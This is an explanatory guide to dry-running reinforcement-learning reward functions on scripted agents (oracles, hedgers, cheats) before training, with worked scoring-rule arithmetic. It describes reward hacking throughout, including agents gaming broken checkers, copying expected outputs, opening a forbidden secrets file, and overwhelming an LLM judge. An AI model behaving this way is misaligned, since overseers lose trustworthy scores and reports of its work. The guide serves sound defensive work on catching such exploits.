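# Testing a Reward Function on Scripted Agents Before Training

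## What the test is and what a reader needs to know first

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it attempt a task many times, giving each attempt a numerical score, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score comes from a reward function, which is a piece of code or sometimes a second model. If the reward function gives high scores to the wrong behaviour, training will produce that behaviour. Designers can look for this fault before training with little effort. They write a few simple agents by hand, so that they know exactly how each one behaves, and check whether the reward function scores them as intended.

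In an example called the four-cause task, an agent must work out why a web service has started returning errors. Exactly one of four possible causes is the true one: a bad configuration change, a full disk, an expired certificate or a failing database. The agent may read logs and run checks, and then it submits a probability for each cause, with the four adding up to 1. The reward function uses the true cause to turn these probabilities into a score. *MLOps Pipeline Debugger*, a training environment on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is a real example of this sort of task. It generates a broken machine-learning run with one planted bug, lets the agent read files and run sanity checks, and grades its diagnosis against the bug.

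### Policy, episode, return

An agent's rule for choosing what to do is its policy. A language model in training is a policy, and so is a ten-line script that opens no logs and always names the disk as the cause. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the first error message to the final score. The return is the total reward the agent collects over the episode. In the four-cause task the only reward comes at the end, so the return is that score. In *MLOps Pipeline Debugger* the agent also earns 0.02 for each new file it reads and loses 0.02 for needlessly rereading one, and the return includes these amounts along with the marks for the diagnosis. Textbook definitions of the return often shrink later rewards by a discount factor. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, language-model training normally leaves that factor at 1, so the return is a plain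 sum.

Language models are usually trained this way with policy-gradient algorithms. Lambert simplifies their update to the direction in which to change the model's weights to make an action more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. A positive number makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The raw return is a poor choice for that number because 0.6 may be an excellent score on a hard fault and a bad one on an easy fault. The algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the return, which leaves the advantage, or how much better the attempt did than expected.

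Group-relative training, commonly in the form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes its baseline from the model's own attempts. *GRPO without the maths* (2026) explains that the trainer runs the same problem several times, averages the scores, and subtracts the average from each score to get that attempt's advantage. Suppose the model tries one fault eight times, scoring 1 twice and 0 six times. The average is 0.25, so the two successful attempts get an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. Training then makes whatever the model did in the two successful attempts more likely, whether it read the logs carefully or guessed. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that fault.

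The Chinese company z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, went back to an older method, PPO, for long tasks. Instead of using the group average, PPO has a second model, the critic, predict how well an attempt will go. The advantage is the difference between the attempt's score and that prediction. In both methods the scores come from the reward function, and neither algorithm checks whether they reflect what the designer wanted.

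### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the designer of the four-cause task wants to be lenient, so the reward is 1 if the agent gave the true cause a probability of at least 0.2, and 0 otherwise. An agent that reads the logs and puts 0.9 on one cause is right most of the time, but it scores 0 when it is wrong because only 0.1 is left for the other causes. An agent that reads nothing and gives every cause 0.25 scores 1 in every episode. When attempts of both kinds land in the same group, only the diagnosis based on the logs can score below the group average. Over many groups, training drifts towards a model that answers without reading the logs.

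This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward by behaviour the designer did not want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists "reward gaming" and "specification gaming" among the other names for it or for something very similar. Reward hacking doesn't require malice. *Countdown-Code* (2026) distinguishes it from scheming, in which a model pursues objectives fundamentally at odds with its designer's. The agent that always splits its bets has no such objective and is only doing what the formula rewards. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, whose years of reinforcement learning work included Google's Gemini models, gives two cases that work the same way. A coding agent rewarded only for passing tests copies the expected outputs into its program. A customer-support agent whose reward depends on a ticket's status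 clicks "resolve" while the customer still has the problem.

Training on a faulty reward function wastes the run and can also make the model behave worse on unrelated tasks. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained an open-weight language model on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and a checker that the model could fool. The models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned on evaluations unrelated to coding, including one in which a trading assistant can frame a colleague for a compliance violation. Models trained on a patched version of the environment did not become more misaligned. The experiment used one model and one environment, and the effect mostly vanished when the prompt described cheating as acceptable. But a designer who does not know that the reward is faulty has no reason to add such a prompt.

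### The dry run

A dry run scores scripted agents with the real reward code, without any learning. Each agent is an archetype that stands for one kind of behaviour, and the designer writes down its intended score before running anything.

For a task in which the agent reports probabilities, four kinds of behaviour matter most. The oracle receives the true answer and submits it through the same interface as a real agent. The uniform hedger gives every option the same probability, which is 0.25 in the four-cause task. The blind guesser puts full confidence on a random option, so in that task it is right in one episode out of four; an episode in which it guesses correctly is called a lucky guess. The confidently wrong agent puts nearly all the probability on a false answer, for instance 0.97 on the disk and 0.01 on each of the other causes when the true cause is an expired certificate.

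Under the lenient rule, the blind guesser averages 0.25, the confidently wrong agent gets 0, and the oracle gets 1, as expected. But the uniform hedger also gets 1, so the reward doesn't distinguish between knowing the answer and knowing nothing. The designer can stop testing there, after only a handful of function calls. A training run would have taken days and been expensive, and it would have revealed the flaw only to someone who read the model's attempts instead of just watching its average reward.

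The dry run needs the real code and the real answer key because a formula that is sound on paper can still score the data wrongly. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) tests a short scoring function on four hand-written outputs for a task that extracts facts from old military press releases about Afghanistan. One output is entirely right, one is partly right, and one is a sentence where the code expects structured data. These three score as they should. The fourth correctly names the province of Paktia but loses the mark because the answer key has "paktya", an odd spelling that occurs in 197 of the 4,822 items. An oracle scripted to copy its answer from the key would have scored full marks without exposing this problem.

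### Where the practice comes from

The idea goes back at least to Andy Jones's 2021 blog post on debugging reinforcement learning. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, part of the documentation for the AgileRL software library, still recommends the post. Jones advised building "probe agents". Some are cheat agents, which get information the real agent would not have. Others are automatons, whose behaviour the programmer writes by hand. In Jones's example, an automaton revealed that a navigation environment was broken.

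An automaton makes errors easier to locate because it doesn't learn. When a learning agent fails to find its way to a goal, the cause might be the learning rate, the network, too little training, bad luck or the environment, and the symptoms look much alike. If a hand-written rule for walking to a goal gives results that make no sense, the programmer has only the rule and the environment to inspect, and the rule is a few lines long. The oracle of the dry run is both a cheat agent and an automaton. The dry run applies Jones's advice to a narrower target, the reward function, and adds the habit of writing the intended scores down first.

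No canonical paper describes the version with four archetypes. Practitioners have made a habit of it, and they choose their own agents. *PRobe*, a code-review environment on Hugging Face, includes a script that runs four agents through the same scoring function that its GRPO training uses. One is an oracle, one comments on random lines, and the other two are cheats. The "keyword spammer" puts every known bug name into a single comment on a line that does not exist. The "line flooder" writes "potential issue" on every fifth line. The script reports a pass for each cheat that earns less than 40% of the oracle's average. It also contains the full ranking that the author expected, but doesn't compare the results with it.

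Centific, a company that builds training environments for AI laboratories, found rewards that failed this kind of test badly. It runs an oracle, an adversary, a do-nothing agent and a random agent on each task before it runs a real model. *How flawed RL environments can produce misleading AI agent scores*, by Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues, describes one task on which the oracle made 75 tool calls. The adversary made none and wrote a paragraph claiming to have done and checked all the work. The adversary got full marks on four lines of the grading rubric, and the oracle got zero on three of those. Across 16 tasks, the adversary beat the oracle on 13. The article is partly an advertisement for Centific's audits, but the faults it describes were in Centific's own environments, and a vendor has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

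Researchers have also begun to use related tests. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment, put scripted policies through a set of checks, all of which had to pass before any model was run. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks whose correct reward can be computed exactly, and compares the imperfect checker with that reward on a grid of probes before training. When an exact reward is available, this comparison is a stronger check than a dry run. Most designers don't have one, but they can still use an archetype if they know how the agent behaves and roughly what reward that behaviour deserves.

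### What the dry run is easily confused with

Testing the learning algorithm is a separate job. AgileRL supplies "probe environments" for it, which are toy tasks that help confirm that an algorithm is learning correctly. For example, if a task has one step, one available action and a reward that is always 1, a critic that fails to learn to predict 1 has a bug. The environment is known to be correct, so the test checks only the learner. A dry run contains no learner, so a team can pass it with a broken training loop or fail it with a working one.

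A dry run and an evaluation of a trained model both produce a table of agents and scores, which is perhaps why people confuse them. An evaluator trusts the scoring and uses it to learn about the model, whereas the designer in a dry run already knows the agents and uses them to test the scoring. Mukherji and colleagues give the example of an agent that scores 60%, which may be a weak agent or a capable one in a broken environment. You can't tell which from the score alone. Designers can also judge a reward without training a model. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) considers judging a learned reward function by training policies on it and measuring how well they do, but rejects this method because training any policy in its environments takes a lot of resources. The paper instead compares how the learned reward and the true one rank a large set of recorded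 episodes. A dry run does something similar, but with far fewer episodes and with the designer's stated intentions in place of the true reward.

Unit tests are automatic checks that programmers write for single pieces of code. *MLOps Pipeline Debugger* gives 0.15 for the right category of failure, 0.25 for the right file and 0.30 for the right field in it, and subtracts 0.05 if the agent submits a diagnosis after reading fewer than three files. A programmer should write a unit test for each of these amounts. But those tests can't show whether an agent that opens many files and then guesses can outscore one that reads three and gets most of the diagnosis right, because that depends on all the amounts together over a whole episode. The lenient rule in the four-cause task would pass its unit tests, because it gives 1 at a probability of 0.2 and 0 at 0.19, as its author wrote it. The mistake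 appears only when someone submits four equal probabilities and looks at the score.

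## Choosing and scripting the archetypes

The designer first writes down how the agents' scores should rank, because they can only recognize a wrong score if they have already decided what it should be. They then script the four core archetypes, two agents with partial knowledge, and one agent for each shortcut they can think of.

### The ranking comes first

Almost any table of scores looks reasonable once you see it, so it helps to write down beforehand how the agents should compare. If a designer has written that the uniform hedger must score far below an agent that has read the logs, and the hedger scores 0.7, the designer has to fix the reward or admit to a change of mind. Without the written expectation, they could decide that caution deserves some credit and move on.

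For the four-cause task, a sensible ranking from best to worst is the oracle, an honest agent with partial knowledge, the uniform hedger, the blind guesser, and the confidently wrong agent. The ranking applies to averages over many faults. The hedger ranks above the guesser, although both know equally little, because an engineer who trusts the guesser will repair the wrong thing three times out of four.

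The ranking doesn't have to order every pair of agents. An agent that exaggerates what it knows should score below an honest agent with the same knowledge. Whether it should also score below the hedger depends on how much it knows and how heavily the designer wants to punish false confidence. A designer with no firm view should leave that pair out. Ties can also be acceptable. Some checks in *SciResearch-Eval* require the oracle to outscore a sensible heuristic, while others allow a tie.

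A program can enforce a ranking without human review. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), each generated task comes with a dummy submission and a series of score thresholds, from basic to demanding. The pipeline discards a task before training if the thresholds are out of order or if the dummy submission reaches the hardest one.

For *Navital Gym*, a set of training environments for Indian payments, tax and customer support, Bathla (2026) set a limit instead of specifying the order in which scripted agents should score. Agents that read nothing should solve at most 25% of tasks. One of them, which always gives the most common answer, solved 2 of 50 payment tasks. On the public tax tasks, a careless agent that read every document but made two slips solved 80%. Because of the limit, Bathla had to report that the check fails on that set, although 80%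 might otherwise have seemed fair for an agent that had read everything.

### The four core archetypes and two in between

In the table below the true cause is the expired certificate, and the probabilities are in the order configuration, disk, certificate, database.

| Agent | Hidden information it needs | What it submits | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true cause | 0, 0, 1, 0 | Correct answers lose marks |
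| Uniform hedger | None | 0.25 for each | Declining to choose pays |
| Blind guesser | None | 1 on a random cause | Guessing pays as well as investigating |
| Confidently wrong agent | The true cause, in order to avoid it | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | False confidence costs too little |
| Honest agent with partial knowledge | A hint that is right 60% of the time | 0.6 on the hinted cause, 0.133 on each of the others | Incomplete evidence earns nothing |
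| Exaggerator | The same hint | 0.97 on the hinted cause, 0.01 on each of the others | Overstating the evidence pays |

The oracle is the simplest to script, and a low score for it is the easiest failure to interpret. For *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) built 300 tasks in business-management software and used a mathematical solver to find the best solution to each. Carrying out the solver's solution earned full reward on all 300. They explain that a lower score would have meant that the task's setup, the oracle and the checker were inconsistent with one another.

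Before scripting the uniform hedger, the designer has to check how common each cause is in the data, because equal probabilities express complete ignorance only if the four causes are equally common. If bad configuration changes cause half of all faults, an agent can honestly assign them a probability of 0.5 without opening a log. The designer should script that agent too, along with one that assigns them a probability of 1. If either scores close to an agent that investigates, the problem may be the mix of tasks rather than the formula.

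Unlike the other archetypes, the lucky guess makes the same submission as the oracle. A reward that depends only on the submission must score them equally, so the designer should predict a tie for that episode and expect the difference to appear in the guesser's average score across tasks. If the reward also gives credit for gathering evidence, the oracle should read the relevant logs before it answers, and the lucky guess should then score lower. The guesser must never see the answer key, so the designer runs it on every task and afterwards uses the key to find the episodes in which it guessed correctly.

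The confidently wrong agent needs the answer key because a wrong-looking answer picked at random will sometimes be right. The choice of wrong answer also matters. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four programs that check mathematical answers. One allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards. A script that submitted only wildly wrong numbers would have missed this. For numerical tasks, the designer also needs a near miss and should try it on large and small answers.

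These four agents are all extremes, while a model in training is usually somewhere between them. A reward can rank the four correctly and still fail to discourage exaggeration. Suppose the reward is 1 when the agent gives its highest probability to the true cause and 0 otherwise, with ties counting as wrong. The oracle scores 1, and the hedger and the confidently wrong agent both score 0. But an honest agent that reports 0.6 for a cause always gets the same score as an exaggerator that reports 0.97 for it.

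To compare those two fairly, the designer has to know exactly what they know. One way is to have the script generate a hint from the answer key and give the same hint to both:

```
make_hint(true_cause, causes):
    with probability 0.6:
        return true_cause
    otherwise:
        return a random cause other than true_cause

honest_partial(hint, causes):
    put 0.6 on hint
    put 0.4 / 3 on each other cause

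exaggerator(hint, causes):
    put 0.97 on hint
    put 0.01 on each other cause
```

When the four causes are equally common, the honest agent should report a probability of 0.6. The hint correctly names the certificate in 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% of episodes. It wrongly names the certificate in 0.25 × 0.133 = 3.3% of episodes for each of the other three causes, or 10% in all. So when the hint names the certificate, it is right 15 times out of 25, or 60% of the time.

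The calculation changes when the causes are not equally likely. If configuration changes account for half of the faults and the other causes for a sixth each, a hint that names the certificate is right only 47% of the time. An agent that still reports a confidence of 0.6 is overconfident without its author noticing, and a reward that penalizes it may be working correctly.

### One agent for each shortcut

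After these six, the designer scripts agents that cheat, looking for the simplest behaviour that would earn each kind of mark. In the four-cause task, an agent could submit a probability of 1 for every cause. The rules forbid a total of 4, but if the code never checks the total, this agent gets full marks on every fault. If the parser looks for the name of the cause anywhere in the text, an agent can earn the marks by naming all four. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of how faulty answer checkers affect training, simulates an extreme version of this parsing flaw by rewarding any output that contains a chosen keyword.

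The constant answer is worth scripting for nearly every task, because it can expose faults that the oracle misses. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to write a replacement for a program that compares software version numbers. The supplied program was broken and reported success for every comparison, even obviously false ones. The checker scored a replacement by how well it agreed with the supplied program. The agent worked this out by experiment and earned full reward by submitting a program that always reports success. An oracle that copied the supplied program's answers would also have earned full reward, so it would not have exposed the fault.

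Other people's lists can supply further ideas. *envfuzz* (hinanohart, 2026), a tool that attacks training environments before publication, sorts the attacks into four classes: finishing early without doing any work, earning marks for correct formatting alone, adding keywords or length until they outweigh correctness, and repeating information that the environment leaks. *AGENTS.md* (Humanlearning), the building instructions for an environment where a model repairs faulty access controls in a web application, requires tests for two shortcuts particular to that job. One repair blocks the attacker by denying access to everybody, including legitimate users. The other hard-codes the names in the visible example and fails when the test changes them.

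A designer can learn more from a cheat's score if the cheat does only one thing wrong. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes 40 scripted cheats for two tasks, and most of the cheats do the entire job honestly and then add one forbidden act. (Ghosh calls the cheats "oracles" and the honest scripts "solutions".) In one task, an agent has to replace a leaked credential without opening a file that holds other services' secrets. One cheat replaces the credential correctly but searches every file in the project for leftover copies, including the forbidden one. If it scores 0, the search must be the reason, because it did everything else right. A cheat that also botched the replacement would score 0 even if the reward function ignored the forbidden file.

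The cheat was also realistic. When Ghosh ran three Claude models on the task, they opened the forbidden file in 11 of 24 episodes, usually through this kind of search.

An oracle script makes it easy to produce many such agents. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for testing agents in simulated apps, alters the oracle's actions in ways that are known to either keep the solution valid or spoil it. The checker should accept the valid variants and reject the spoiled ones. A designer who is thinking only about cheats can easily forget to test the valid variants.

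### Through the model's own interface

The tempting way to test an oracle is to take the correct answer from the key and hand it straight to the scoring function. A model can't do that. It writes text, a parser extracts the answer from the text, and only then does the scoring function run. The test has to follow the same path:

```
too short:   score(task.true_answer, task)

full path:   text   = oracle.write_reply(task)
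             answer = training_parser(text)
             score(answer, task)
```

Suppose the parser in the four-cause task expects "1.0" and can't read "100%". The oracle gets full marks in the short test, but a model that diagnoses every fault correctly and writes percentages gets zero. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a manual based on failed training runs, lists the answer extractor among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

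The full path is still not enough if the oracle writes only in its author's preferred format. Xin rewrote correct mathematical answers without changing their meaning and ran them through the four checking programs. The most tolerant program accepted 95.2% of the variants within its stated scope, and the strictest accepted only 53.8%. Many of the failures came from trivial differences, such as a full stop or a line break after the answer. In one common configuration, spacing and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures.

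Bathla found a similar fault after publishing scores. The instructions for the payment tasks did not specify a layout for the answer, and some models grouped the details under a label. The grader read only the top level, so it treated correct values as missing. Once it accepted one level of grouping, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 26 to 32 out of 50. An oracle written by Bathla would naturally have used the layout that the grader expected.

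So the designer should write more than one oracle. For the four-cause task, a second could list the causes in a different order, use percentages, and add a sentence of explanation before the numbers. It should score the same as the first if the rules allow these changes; otherwise, the designer should state the restrictions in the instructions to the model. In longer tasks the method can vary too. Ghosh wrote two honest solutions to the key-replacement task, one with a command-line tool and one with a Python program that sends requests directly, so that the grader could not reward one way of working and reject another.

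The untrained model's own attempts can add test cases the author would never have scripted, with the odd phrasings and detours that the reward will have to score in practice. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which trains agents to obey written policies, recommends running the base model's attempts through the checker before training, to see whether it refuses any action the task requires. With the paper's own rules, the checker wrongly refused legitimate actions in 26 of the 71 training attempts that completed the task but counted as violations. Unlike a scripted agent, a base model has no intended score, so somebody has to read its attempts.

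Archetypes also need the same tools and limits as the model. Ghosh's scripts issue commands one block at a time, as a model would, and the recorded harness handles both the same way. In the key-replacement task, a model gets 45 steps, at most 120 seconds per command, and at most 12,000 characters of each command's output. An oracle that runs outside such limits can hide the fact that even a capable model couldn't finish the task within them.

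The oracle's only privilege is access to the answer, and that access must be limited to testing. If the model can reach the answer file during training, reading it might become the easiest way to cheat the reward. Humanlearning's instructions allow the oracle internal access for testing but forbid exposing any of it to the model during training. Ghosh also searches every container image that the agent can reach for the expected answers.

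### PRobe's four agents

The script in *PRobe*, the code-review environment, gets the interface right because all four scripted agents write their reviews as text and send them to the reward function that training uses. Each review contains a list of comments and an overall decision, such as a request for changes. Each comment has a line number, some text, a severity, a category, and a verdict on whether the bug is an accident or a deliberate backdoor.

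The perfect oracle looks up the planted bugs and comments on the middle of the affected lines for each one. Each comment combines the first keyword listed for that bug, the description from the key and a demand for an immediate fix. The oracle also copies the correct verdicts and the correct decision. The random agent comments on random lines that there may be an issue "worth investigating", and gives random verdicts and a random decision. However, it is scripted to write as many comments as there are bugs, a number that a model would not know.

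The keyword spammer's one comment lists fifteen kinds of bug, from "sql injection" to "buffer overflow". Like the line flooder, it always requests changes, so both cheats are right whenever requesting changes is the correct decision.

The script then draws a bar chart of the average rewards. According to the chart's title, the oracle scoring far above the random agent, and the random agent far above the spammer, "validates reward is hard to game". The title is hard-coded, so it would be the same even if the spammer had scored highest.

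The script never uses the expected ranking, so the ranking can't reveal this problem either. If a cheat reaches the 40% mark, the script prints FAIL and keeps running. It doesn't check the random agent.

Even the 40% check can pass a broken reward function. The script divides each cheat's average by the oracle's, but if the oracle's average is zero or negative, it sets the ratio to zero, which counts as a pass. A reward function that gave perfect reviews nothing would therefore get two passes. According to a comment in the code, the oracle is supposed to confirm that the grader awards maximum credit, but the script never compares the oracle's score with the maximum. Two short assertions, one for the oracle's score and one for the ranking, would fix most of these problems.

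The choice of cheats is harder to repair. According to the script's comments, the spammer tests that the right words on the wrong line earn nothing, and the flooder tests that vague words earn nothing even on the right line. Each cheat fails one of the two conditions. None of the agents meets both without reading the code, although combining the two existing cheats takes only a few lines:

```
keyword_flooder(task):
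    for every fifth line of the code:
        add a comment on that line listing all fifteen kinds of bug
    decision = request changes
```

The reward's penalty for false comments may be large enough to make this agent lose, but nobody can tell without running it. The set also lacks an honest reviewer that finds half of the bugs, so it can't show whether partial work scores higher than flooding. If the script passes and its oracle scores well, the author has learned that two cheats earn less than 40% of the oracle's average on ten tasks. That result is useful, but it is far from showing that the reward is hard to game.

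### How many archetypes are enough

Published lists of exploits differ in length because they divide the subject differently. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* sorts exploits in coding tasks into 54 categories. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own deliberately exploitable checker. Ghosh needed 22 cheats for a small programming task and 18 for the key replacement.

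The right number of archetypes depends mostly on how much freedom the agent has. A submission in the four-cause task is four numbers, so the six agents in the table and a handful of malformed submissions cover most of what can happen to the final score. An agent that can run any command on a computer has far more ways to go wrong, and no list will cover them all.

A designer can test the set of archetypes by deliberately breaking the reward function, for example by reversing a sign, removing the check that probabilities add up to 1, or restoring the lenient rule that rewards any probability of at least 0.2. After each change, at least one archetype should move out of its intended place. If none does, the set needs another agent. This test is limited to gaps the designer can imagine, because the designer also thought up the archetypes.

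Designers script the exploits they have thought of, which are often the ones they have already blocked. PRobe required the right words on the right line, and its scripts included one cheat without the line and one without the words. Ghosh's longer list also had gaps. Early versions missed a file in the agent's own folder that replaced the real testing program and printed a false pass. A hostile review then found that a program could memorise an entire list of test data unnoticed. Another script wrote a secret backwards into a file and scored 1 instead of 0. Ghosh fixed each flaw and added a script for it where one was missing, but still concludes that "No oracle set is complete."

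Some exploits would be hard for anyone to guess. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, used its checker as a reward in training experiments. The agent learned to put strings that looked like increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the language model judging part of the result and led it to accept wrong answers. A check on style stopped this, but it was added only after training had revealed the exploit.

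The best remedy is to get ideas from sources other than the designer. A colleague who did not write the reward can write the cheats, as in Ghosh's hostile review. The untrained model's attempts can also reveal cheats. Prime Intellect, a company that runs reinforcement learning in many domains, found in its experiments that how often a model shows a hack before training can predict whether the hack will take over. If a designer samples a few hundred attempts from the base model and three of them name every possible cause, that shortcut is worth scripting, even if it looks silly.

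Training runs also supply archetypes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its runs every one to three days, across 147 environments. It treated a large cluster of sessions with exactly the same score as a likely sign that a constant answer was earning reward. It also reconstructed the three best sessions in each environment to see what the agent had produced. By then a team has already done some of the training that a dry run is meant to save, but it can turn each exploit into a script and run that script against every later version of the reward.

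## What each archetype scores under common reward formulas

After defining the archetypes, the designer can calculate by hand what each one should score. If the reward depends only on the submitted probabilities, this takes a few lines of arithmetic per agent, and the results can rule out a formula before anyone writes code for it.

### Proper scoring rules

Weather forecasters faced the same problem decades ago. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, announcing 30% should give her the highest average score, so that she has no reason to announce any other number. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Brier proposed a well-known one in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed such rules into a general way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

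The review *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the exact definition. Suppose an agent in the four-cause task believes the probabilities q and submits the probabilities p. Let S(p, q) be its expected score if its beliefs are right. The scoring rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every possible p and q, which means that no submission has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if only the honest submission reaches the maximum. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, an agent can misreport its beliefs without lowering its expected score.

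Under a proper scoring rule, an honest agent still loses marks for a wrong answer. For example, an agent that believes the disk is full will submit that diagnosis and lose marks if the actual problem is an expired certificate.

### Four formulas compared

Four formulas cover most of what a designer is likely to try for the four-cause task:

- Top-answer accuracy gives 1 if the highest probability is on the true cause and 0 otherwise. If several causes tie for the highest, the code picks one of them at random.
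- The linear score is the probability on the true cause minus 1/4.
- The rescaled Brier score is 1 − B/0.75. To get B, take the difference between each submitted probability and the truth (1 for the true cause, 0 for the others), square the four differences and add them up.
- The logarithmic score is 1 plus the base-4 logarithm of the probability on the true cause.

The constants in the last three formulas give the uniform hedger a score of zero. For the Brier score, the hedger's B is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, so it scores 1 − 0.75/0.75 = 0. The confidently wrong agent puts 0.97 on the disk and 0.01 on each other cause, including the true one. Its B is 0.97² + 0.99² + 2 × 0.01² = 1.92, so it scores 1 − 1.92/0.75 = −1.56.

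The table shows each agent's average score over many faults when the four causes are equally common. The last row is a version of the confidently wrong agent that assigns zero probability to the true cause.

| Agent | Top-answer accuracy | Linear | Rescaled Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest agent, hint right 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
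| Exaggerator, same hint | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.03 | −0.34 |
| Uniform hedger | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind guesser | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | −∞ |
| Confidently wrong, 0.97 on a false cause | 0 | −0.24 | −1.56 | −2.32 |
| Confidently wrong, 1 on a false cause | 0 | −0.25 | −1.67 | −∞ |

Accuracy gives the honest agent and the exaggerator the same score, and it also ties the hedger with the blind guesser. It is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which cause the submission ranks first. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, and both put the exaggerator below the hedger, by a tiny margin under the Brier score and a wide one under the logarithmic score. The designer may have left that pair out of the intended ranking, in which case the choice of formula determines their order.

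An agent that gives the true cause a probability of exactly 0 gets minus infinity from the logarithm, and one such score makes the average of the whole batch minus infinity. The blind guesser then ranks below the confidently wrong agent, but only because its script assigns its choice a probability of 1 and the other script assigns 0.97. With 0.97 on its random choice, the guesser averages −1.50 and ranks above the confidently wrong agent, as intended. Before the dry run, a designer who uses the logarithm should therefore set a minimum probability in the reward code and give the two scripts the same level of confidence.

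Of the two strictly proper rules, only the rescaled Brier score depends on how an agent spreads probability across the false causes. If an agent puts 0.4 on the true cause, its logarithmic score is 0.34 however it spreads the remaining 0.6. Its rescaled Brier score is 0.36 if it spreads the 0.6 evenly, and 0.04 if it puts all of it on one false cause. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) adds the two kinds of score together to train a model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options. It describes the logarithmic part as punishing confident errors heavily, and the Brier part as bounded and taking every option into account.

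In forecasting, a skill score gives some reference forecast 0 and a perfect forecast 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. This happens because the divisor depends on how the events turned out. The rescaled Brier score avoids this problem because it divides by the uniform hedger's B, which is 0.75 whichever cause is true. If a designer replaces 0.75 with the average B of some reference agent on the current batch, the divisor depends on the outcomes and the score may no longer be proper.

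Under the rescaled Brier score, zero is the uniform hedger's score, so an agent can score above zero without investigating. For example, when configuration changes cause half of all faults and each of the other three causes accounts for a sixth, an agent that submits those frequencies without opening a log averages 0.11.

### How ties can give the hedger full marks

Accuracy looks too simple to get wrong, but the uniform hedger submits a four-way tie every time, and its score depends entirely on what the code does with ties. Two common ways of writing the reward are:

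```
first_max:   answer = position of the largest probability
                      (a tie goes to the earliest position)
             reward = 1 if answer == true_position else 0

at_least:    reward = 1 if p[true_position] >= max(p) else 0
```

Under `first_max`, the hedger always answers with the first cause in the list. If the list always starts with the configuration change, the hedger is right in a quarter of episodes when the causes are equally common, and in half of them when configuration changes make up half the faults. If whoever built the dataset wrote each list as the true cause followed by three wrong ones, and nobody shuffled them, the hedger gets full accuracy on every fault. Under `at_least`, it gets full accuracy in any order, because it gives no cause a higher probability than the true one.

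Testing with the oracle can't reveal this flaw because the oracle never submits a tie. Gneiting and Raftery avoid the problem by sharing the credit, so a four-way tie earns 1/4 whichever cause is true. They call a rule symmetric if relabelling the outcomes leaves the score unchanged. A simple way to check for this is to score the hedger on one fault with the causes listed in several orders. `first_max` gives 1 in some orders and 0 in others.

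### The linear score

Under the linear score, the exaggerator in the table earns 0.34, while the honest agent with the same hint earns 0.16. A designer who tests only the oracle, the hedger and a fully confident wrong agent will probably approve the score, because those agents earn 0.75, 0 and −0.25, which have the intended signs and order.

An agent that has read some of the logs might believe the four causes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it submits those numbers, it expects to place 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30 on the true cause. If it puts everything on the most likely cause, it expects 0.40. Subtracting 1/4 changes these scores to 0.05 and 0.15, so the gap is still 0.10. The expected linear score is an average of the agent's beliefs, weighted by the probabilities it submits, so the agent maximizes it by putting all the weight on the most likely cause. Gneiting and Raftery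 reject the linear score for this reason in their discussion of continuous quantities, despite what they call "its intuitive appeal".

Under the rescaled Brier score the same agent expects 0.07 if it is honest and −0.60 if it overclaims. The expected value of B splits into two parts:

```
expected B  =  sum of (p_j − q_j)²  +  1 − sum of q_j²
```

The agent controls only the first part, which is the squared distance between what it submits and what it believes. That part is zero only when the two match. The second part comes from the agent's uncertainty, which it can lower only by finding out more. With these beliefs the second part is 0.70, and overclaiming adds another 0.50.

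A right-or-wrong reward can be equivalent to the linear score. Suppose the model names one cause, drawn at random according to its probabilities, and gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its average reward is the probability it gave to the true cause. Training on that reward therefore pushes the model towards always naming the most likely cause, even where the evidence barely favours it.

### Lucky guesses and blind guessers

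Under the rescaled Brier score, the blind guesser gets 1 in the quarter of episodes where its guess is lucky and −1.67 in the rest, for an average of −1. Designers who confuse a single lucky guess with the blind guesser's overall performance may mistake that 1 for a fault in the formula, but if the reward depends only on the submission, no formula can lower it without also lowering the oracle's score.

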